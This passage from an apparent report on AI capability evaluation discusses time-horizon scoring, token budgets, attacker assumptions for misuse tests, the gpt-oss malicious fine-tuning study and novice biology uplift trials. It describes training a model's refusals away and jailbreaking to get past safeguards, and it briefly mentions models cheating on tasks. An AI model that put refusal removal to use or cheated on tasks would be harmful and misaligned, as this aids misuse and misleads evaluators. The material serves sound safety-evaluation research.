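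METR didn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Two laboratories with the same tasks and the same rule about cheating could therefore get different horizons if one worded its instructions more strictly.

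### Success half the time or four times in five

The success rate chosen for a time horizon is part of the scoring too. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same runs and the same fitted curve.

The shape of the curve explains the gap. METR assumes that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The odds fall from 4 to 1 at the 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes to 1 to 1 at the 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Task length doubles about 3.4 times between those horizons, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. By the same arithmetic, the model would succeed on about 40 percent of tasks that take a person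 9 hours 38 minutes, and its 90 percent horizon would be about 7 minutes.

Choosing a different success rate can also change which model is ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had published at the time, but its 80 percent horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed this to Opus doing relatively well on longer tasks, which made its curve flatter.

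The 50 percent figures reasonably support the conclusion that Opus 4.5 solves harder tasks than earlier models, but not that it is more reliable. Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because the confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper end was unrealistic and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks.

METR has since enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours has risen from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The larger set gives more precise estimates for recent models. But METR found that the estimates also changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A researcher who compared one model's old horizon with another model's new one would be changing both the model and the test.

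### Fixed budgets and repeated attempts

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) compared five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or took an interest in, all of them open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Every model worked without human help in the same harness and had one attempt per conjecture, with the same limits of $300 and 72 hours.

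GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

The score of two out of 68 supports a comparison between the five models at $300 per problem. The total of five supports the claim that Astra can solve these particular conjectures when someone pays for enough attempts. It can't show how far Astra is ahead of the other four models, because they didn't get the extra money. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom don't count the further attempts towards the benchmark score.

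The further attempts do help to interpret the original score, though, because they suggest that the two successes in 68 weren't luck. Astra solved one of those two conjectures in all six completed attempts and the other in all four. It solved three others less reliably, one in two of four attempts and two in one of three attempts each. It solved none of another 56 conjectures, on which it completed between two and five attempts each, 172 in total. Astra therefore seems to solve a couple of the conjectures nearly every time, a few sometimes, and most rarely or never, rather than having a 3 percent chance on each.

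The other models' scores of zero are harder to interpret because each model had only one attempt at each of Astra's two conjectures. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each one would fail on both a quarter of the time.

Even the fixed budget didn't work quite as planned, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the harness charged for Astra's tokens at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and its failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this afterwards by counting only solutions that had cost at most $300 at the real prices, which removed one solution that had cost $405.

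They acknowledge a remaining flaw. Astra could check its budget as it worked, but when it had spent $300, the harness still showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if it had known the true amount. The conditions to hold fixed therefore include both the budget and what the model is told about it.

Equal spending also buys different amounts of computation for different models. At these prices, $300 bought roughly half as many tokens for Astra as for Sol. A dollar budget suits a claim about what a sum of money can achieve, while a token budget is a closer fit for a claim about how well each model uses computation.

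The task itself also affects what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines when others translated it into Lean. A model might find a proof but run out of money while translating it, so a low score on this benchmark is only weak evidence of poor mathematical ability.

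By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page separately lists solutions from the official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and other sources. The total of 17 doesn't replace the 3 percent, because it isn't one model's score under one budget. The published proofs will matter for later comparisons, however, because future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI notes that researchers can correct for this by leaving out the problems solved before a model's training data ended and comparing all models on the rest.

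### Scores at every budget

A researcher who records how much each success cost can report more than one score. If a run has a limit of ten million tokens, the records also show how many tasks the model had solved after one million, two million and so on. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, turn such records into a curve. When each task is simply solved or not, the height of the curve at t tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then:

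S(t) = (number of attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (total number of attempts)

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on computer security tasks, does the same with costs in dollars. Its agents weren't told their overall budget, which makes it safer to read results from the lower part of the curve. An agent told it has $300 may spend the first $100 exploring, and so do worse at that point than it would with a $100 limit.

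McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested three generations of models from each of two companies. They used one shared harness with compaction and ran five attempts per task under each form of feedback. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and raised the token limits well above usual. The average gains, in percentage points, varied greatly between benchmarks.

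| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

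The size of the gain depends on where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between one million and ten million tokens. The small gains in the table are measured from the much higher token limits that testers often use for those benchmarks. A curve of performance against token budget shows both results, and readers can look up the budget they have in mind.

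Plotting score against tokens used shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, which the final score alone can't show. If it was, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. On TerminalBench, the curves of all six models were still rising at ten million tokens, whereas on HealthBench they had all levelled off before the usual limit of 16,000.

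A model whose score levels off as it uses more tokens hasn't necessarily reached its limit, because a different harness might get a higher score from the same number of tokens. For example, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points when it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

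Even the smaller gain relies on lenient scoring, which counts a task as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the tests without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The curves with feedback therefore support claims about work where someone or something can check each answer, such as code with reliable tests. Scoring only the final answer would suit a claim about a model that works unchecked.

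Researchers can also spend the same total number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. Short attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only answers a question. They helped least on tasks in which the model works step by step in a computer environment, because each new attempt starts from the beginning. The same model can therefore score differently under the same token budget, depending on how the tokens are divided.

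McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same token budgets, over a wide range. A low budget can hide progress because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as budgets grew, while later ones generally kept improving.

AISI found the same pattern in computer security. The most advanced models' 80 percent time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Harder tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished one simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

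Raising the success rate by increasing the token budget quickly gets expensive. In an earlier analysis of security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one doubling adds 5 points, for instance, then adding 20 points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

AISI uses the low limit in some comparisons because, without it, the models succeeded so often on the available tasks that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. The limit and a simple harness understate what the models can do, but they keep the horizons measurable and comparable across models.

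The estimated speed of progress depends on the token limit. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that time horizons on its security tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before its July 2026 analysis, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time measured at the lower limit therefore understates progress at the higher one.

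## What should a misuse assessment assume about the attacker?

Researchers who compare models try to keep the conditions the same, but attackers can change them. A misuse assessment therefore considers the worst case, meaning the most effective conditions that a specified attacker could realistically achieve. A lone amateur and an intelligence agency could do very different things with the same model, so the result depends heavily on how much access, skill, money and time the assessors assume the attacker has.

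### What access allows an attacker to change

An attacker might get hold of a model in any of four ways.

| Access | What the attacker controls | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface with safeguards | Prompts, outside tools and the number of attempts | Filter, monitor, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Interface that allows fine-tuning | The same, plus some of the training data | The same, plus check the training data |
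| Stolen weights | Everything, including whether any safeguards remain | Pursue the thief, but not control the copy |
| Openly released weights | Everything, including whether any safeguards remain | Nothing that affects copies people have already downloaded |

If attackers can only send prompts, testers should attack the product as customers receive it. If the service offers fine-tuning, they should also try to train the safeguards away, using data that would get past the developer's checks. If attackers might have the weights, testers should assume the safeguards are gone.

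*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary. Once the weights are public, people can modify the model and pass it on without the developer knowing.

Stolen weights give a thief the same technical freedom, but few people could steal them. Zhang describes a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that sorts potential thieves into five tiers, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. The second tier is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

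A misuse assessment has to consider the attacker's skill and access together. Google DeepMind notes in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction probably couldn't steal its weights, though a cybercrime syndicate might. For a model with private weights, it makes sense to test a novice using the public interface and a skilled group with stolen weights. A novice is unlikely to have the weights unless a thief publishes them, but if the developer publishes them, any novice can get them.

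### Testing with and without safeguards

A misuse assessment has to establish both what the model could do without safeguards and how much risk remains when they are on. The two answers can be far apart, as they are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. But the version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

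If evaluators tested only the public version of Astra, they might conclude that the model lacks the skills, and OpenAI might then protect the weights too weakly. Anyone who read only the rating would overestimate what a criminal could get from an ordinary subscription.

To answer the first question, developers often switch off any filters and test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. To answer the second, they ask testers to attack the complete system with its safeguards on. If the attack fails, developers can't tell from this test alone whether the model was incapable or the safeguards worked. The result may also not last, since someone could discover a new jailbreak the next day.

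Testing the safeguards also requires assumptions about the attacker, because a filter's success rate alone is not enough to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one request through. If the developer bans the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 14 percent, though it rises if the attacker can open more accounts.

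Developers rarely set measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the written safety policies of 12 developers for the organisation SaferAI and found no such target in any of them.

When a model's weights are openly released, its refusal rate is evidence only about users who don't modify it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refused 64.6 percent of a set of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 open models. Those refusals may well stop some casual misuse, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model can remove them.

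### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had estimated the harms of open models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which leaves out what an attacker could do by modifying it.

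Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computation. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That last limit is sensible, since someone who could build such a model wouldn't need OpenAI's.

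The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it for biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. The data included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because this was the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts.

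The effect was largest on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the biological fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. Testing only the released model would have produced a null result that didn't apply to the attacker in question.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a more advanced model whose weights it kept private. It used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what attackers could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

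This comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level beneath Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

The other comparison was with open models that attackers could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one OpenAI benchmark and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on another. On the written questions about threats, it was within the margin of error of all three other models, and it was clearly ahead only on a new benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory work. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

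These comparisons don't meet the equal-effort standard for ranking models, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. If they had put the same effort into the rivals, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller. But OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers already had. The unequal effort made that addition look larger than it was, which is the safer error for this decision.

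#### The cybersecurity results

The fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player defeats a system's security to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges held out of training, the model improved slightly, but within the margin of error, and it scored below o3. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every time unless they received hints.

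Few easy gains were available. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. The browser didn't help much either, because the model left it unused in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, where the model already had extensive training.

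They also tried imitation of a stronger model's successful attempts, and a harness in which gpt-oss proposed several next steps and picked the best. Neither added more than four percentage points.

Repeating the attempts was more effective, but Wallace and colleagues estimated, by fitting a curve to their results, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of public code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't, because hundreds of failed break-ins would likely attract attention. The same success rate can therefore mean different things for two attackers with the same model and budget.

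#### The release decision

OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision. The argument for release was that even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was on average no more capable than a model OpenAI considered below High, and it added little to what other open models offered.

The margin on the first part may have been narrow, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have fallen short of their assumed attacker. Their specialist datasets were fairly small, their harness was simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their scores are therefore closer to a lower bound on the worst case than to the worst case itself.

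Some evidence suggests that putting biology data back wouldn't bring quick gains. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

The second part of the argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. This is the right measure of what one release changes, but it can miss a gradual increase. If ten developers release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last, every release looks minor but the total rise is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

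Reflection AI's assessment of Beam illustrates the difference. The company rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam had the highest score of the 13 models, at 61 percent, but four others were within about a point of it. All 13 scored at least 48 percent, and a score of 31 percent is better than the median expert's. The test measures knowledge rather than laboratory skill, but a model can add almost nothing to the risk from similar models even when all of them outscore the median expert.

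Beam's rank in that field also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On one computer-based biology task, it ranked eleventh of 13 by average score (27.9 percent) but fifth by its best of three attempts (51.6 percent). The best-of-three ranking is more relevant if the attacker can recognise a good answer; otherwise, the average-score ranking is.

### How much elicitation is enough

OpenAI's attacker had millions of dollars and expert skills, but the High threshold in biology concerns novices. Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, and they treat their results as helping to set an upper bound on the assistance a novice could get. An expert attacker is still relevant to novices, because once one expert has removed a model's refusals and posted the result online, any number of novices can download it. Several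 people had already published "uncensored" versions of earlier open models. For open weights, what a novice can use therefore includes whatever more skilled people choose to share.

In other cases, evaluators need a rule for how much effort to put into elicitation. According to Zhang, OpenAI's policy is "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and to adjust for the access it expects them to have. Under Microsoft's policy, the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors." Extrapolation is necessary because a test lasts weeks and has a fixed budget, while attackers may have years. The estimate of 367 attempts is a small example of such extrapolation.

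Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that the right amount of elicitation is an open question, and that putting in more effort than the attacker would may be too cautious. If bringing out a dangerous skill takes a $10 million project, and the only people who want to misuse the model have $10,000, a developer that tests with $10 million would restrict a model those people couldn't exploit. But a $10,000 test could miss a skill that attackers could bring out with the same budget, because the testers may be less skilled than the attackers. Deciding whether to lean towards caution is separate from estimating what the attacker can do.

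Applying any of these rules requires a description of the attacker, and many developers give little or no detail. Zhang collected the wording of 12 developers' policies as of April 2026. The startup Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions, of an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computation. Amazon wrote only of "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for those weapons or for cyberattacks.

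Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes before they start testing:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

The attacker's money and time, and how much of each an attempt takes, help determine whether a test should count the best of five attempts or the best of 100. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in five attempts and about 87 percent in 100. A developer whose threshold is 50 percent would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

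Assessors still need judgement to turn a profile's "moderate technical sophistication" into a particular harness and number of hours of prompt writing, and two assessors could do that differently. A developer could still choose a conveniently weak attacker, but it would have to write the profile down before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial. Outsiders can then object that the real attackers are richer or more patient, which they can't do when a policy mentions only "low-skilled actors".

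#### Ratings of developers' practice

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on whether it justified the claim that its elicitation methods were thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI received 90 percent, Anthropic and Microsoft received 75 percent each, and five of the 12 developers received zero. These scores cover written commitments, so a developer could test more or less carefully than its policy requires.

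The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, looked at what eight developers reported about their tests. Its benchmark was the European Union's code of practice, which calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. The institute lists elicitation methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

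Even the three developers that reported their methods made different choices. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of its model in its tests on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also used helpful-only versions but didn't say for which tests, so a reader can't tell whether a low score on one of OpenAI's tests reflects the model's ability or its refusals.

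According to both sources, the largest developers pay attention to elicitation, but several others document little or nothing about it. This is a problem for anyone assessing open-weight models, because Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released models that attackers can modify freely. Zhang also found that major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they are concerned about.

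### Improvement after release

Even a perfect test shows only what an attacker could do with the methods available on the day of the test. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning methods improve afterwards, and can make an existing model more capable without the cost of training a new one. Wallace and colleagues mention several improvements they didn't try, including security-testing software and harnesses that divide a task between several copies of a model.

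A developer that hosts its model can retest it to see what better fine-tuning and tools have added, as Microsoft commits to doing at least every six months. If the new result is worrying, the developer can strengthen its safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on adding safeguards later, so its test before release has to allow for several years of improvement by other people, which nobody knows how to forecast precisely.

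Developers' written policies mostly leave this out. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest for taking account of improvements after training, at 50 percent each, while seven of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or less. Ten scored 10 percent or less for tracking risks outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. Meta scored 25 percent on that second measure for acknowledging that a lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

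### What happened when novices used the models

All of these tests measure what a model can do, but OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about what a novice can do with it, which differs enough to need its own experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such laboratory experiment so far.

A randomized trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use language models, which were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results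 didn't know which group a participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This null result doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would succeed, but so few people did in either group that the trial had little power to detect an effect. They calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase.

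Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is still evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models made novices several times more successful at such tasks.

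#### Which attacker the trial resembles

The participants were closer to the attackers described in developers' policies than the word "novice" suggests. Most were undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences, and another third studied other scientific or technical subjects. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject.

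The participants' use of the models was far from the worst case, however. They had four hours of general training in using language models, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although much laboratory work depends on judging what something looks like. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, which suggests they lacked something besides access and effort. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer.

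The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial didn't test the complete public products. It also didn't test malicious fine-tuning, because the participants used the companies' own models without retraining them.

Some of the other conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Other conditions made the work harder, because participants couldn't ask another person for help, study at home or use specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial supports a claim about novices using mid-2025 chatbots on their own for eight weeks, so it gives a developer little reason to release weights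 that an expert could fine-tune in 2027.

#### Later and smaller trials

Different tasks gave a very different result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2026 study in which novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The gap between the two studies is more likely due to the nature of the work than to newer models. A correct answer on a screen completes the task in the computer-based study but is only the beginning of the task in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the models in the computer-based study, which had 57 novices, and the laboratory participants had access to all three. The studies also use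 different measures, and accuracy on a set of questions can rise fourfold without a similar rise in the number of people who complete a long procedure.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but they could check it only for the task of growing cells, and all of their participants had little experience.

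Other laboratory trials have been too small to settle whether AI helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an eight-person trial by Anthropic that found no evidence that its model helped, and a ten-person trial in which the group with AI tended to do better.

The most recent trial, by Reflection AI, involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan a dangerous biological procedure, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival open model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

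Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't show this, because it had no group working without a model. It also tested a weaker attacker than the one in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, since none of the participants had a scientific or technical education. A trial of Beam with science graduates, and with a third group limited to the internet, would come closer to measuring the risk that those policies cover.

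## Should a capability estimate be cautious or unbiased?

Even after a developer decides which attacker to plan for, it won't know exactly how well that attacker would do. Its testers may have missed a better prompt or harness, and their tasks are only a sample of the ones that matter. The developer could report its best guess, which is as likely to be too high as too low, or it could deliberately report a higher figure, because underestimating a dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating it.

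Whether an estimate should be cautious or unbiased is a separate question from which conditions it should assume. The phrase "worst-case estimate" confuses the two, because it could mean a best guess about a very capable attacker or a deliberately high guess about an ordinary one. Suppose a developer has a new model that finds security flaws in websites and is worried about its use by a skilled criminal with a modest budget. The testers' best guess is that this criminal would succeed on 40 percent of websites, and they see a 10 percent chance that the true figure is above 55 percent. The unbiased estimate of 40 percent and the cautious estimate of 55 percent describe the same attacker under the same conditions, and differ only in how they treat the testers' uncertainty.

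Keeping the two choices separate prevents double counting. Testers who have already assumed a skilled criminal shouldn't add 15 points because the criminal might be skilled, but they can reasonably add something for the chance that a skilled criminal would find a method the testers missed.

Whether a cautious estimate is above or below the best guess also depends on the decision. For a firm that might buy the model to check its own website, it would be below.

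### Choosing a single figure

If the developer has to report one figure, the best choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Say that every percentage point of underestimation costs *a* and every point of overestimation costs *b*. Now imagine raising the reported figure, x, by a tiny amount. If the true value is above x, this saves *a* per point, and if the true value is below x, it costs an extra *b* per point. Raising x is worthwhile until the two effects balance:

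a × P(true value is above x) = b × P(true value is below x)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the balance comes where P(true value is below x) = a/(a + b). The best single figure is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of what the testers believe. If underestimating is nine times as harmful as overestimating, that is the 90th percentile, or 55 percent in the example. If both errors are equally harmful, it is the median, 40 percent. For a buyer who loses four times as much from overestimating as from underestimating, it is the 20th percentile.

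The cost ratio determines which percentile to use as the cautious figure, but the safety margin, the gap between that figure and the best guess, also depends on how uncertain the testers are. If more thorough tests left the best guess at 40 percent but lowered the 90th percentile from 55 to 48, the margin would shrink from 15 points to 8. A fixed rule such as "always add 10 points" would make the margin too small for rough tests and too large for careful ones.

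Statisticians call a method unbiased if its errors average out to zero, so a median estimate isn't necessarily unbiased in their sense. A reader who wants to calculate expected losses usually needs the mean, which can differ a lot from the median when the uncertainty is lopsided. For example, METR's main time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval that extended about 6 hours below that figure and 29 hours above it.

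### Deciding whether to act

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add protections before a release. For these, the developer needs the probability p that the model has crossed a threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 99p from doing nothing and 1 − p from acting. Acting is better when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1 percent.

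In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the same rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L.

A cautious estimate can lead to the wrong decision if it weighs the two possible errors differently from the developer. Suppose the threshold for stronger protections is again a 50 percent success rate. After the more thorough tests, the 90th percentile is 48 percent, which is below the threshold. But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is still about a 5.5 percent chance that the true rate is above 50 percent. If leaving out needed protections is 99 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, the developer should add them, because that chance is greater than 1 percent.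 To reach the same decision from a single figure, it would have to compare the threshold with the 99th percentile, which is about 54.5 percent.

The calculation is only as accurate as the cost ratio and probabilities used in it. Nobody can measure the harm from a misused model to within a factor of two, and the testers' probabilities are partly a matter of judgement. But a developer that refuses to choose a ratio still implies one through its decisions. If it waits for its best guess to reach the threshold, for instance, it in effect treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

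### Who should weigh the costs?

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should apply such cost ratios or leave them to the people who use the science. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists can't avoid applying them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

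Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence could be strong enough for a vet to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor to give it to children, so no single verdict would suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and let each user weigh the consequences of being wrong in their own case, or else make a separate decision for each use.

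His argument applies well to AI evaluations. The conclusion that a model is below a threshold depends on both the test results and a judgment of how bad a mistake would be. A company needs stronger evidence for that conclusion if it plans to publish the model's weights than if it will only host the model, because it can't take back published weights.

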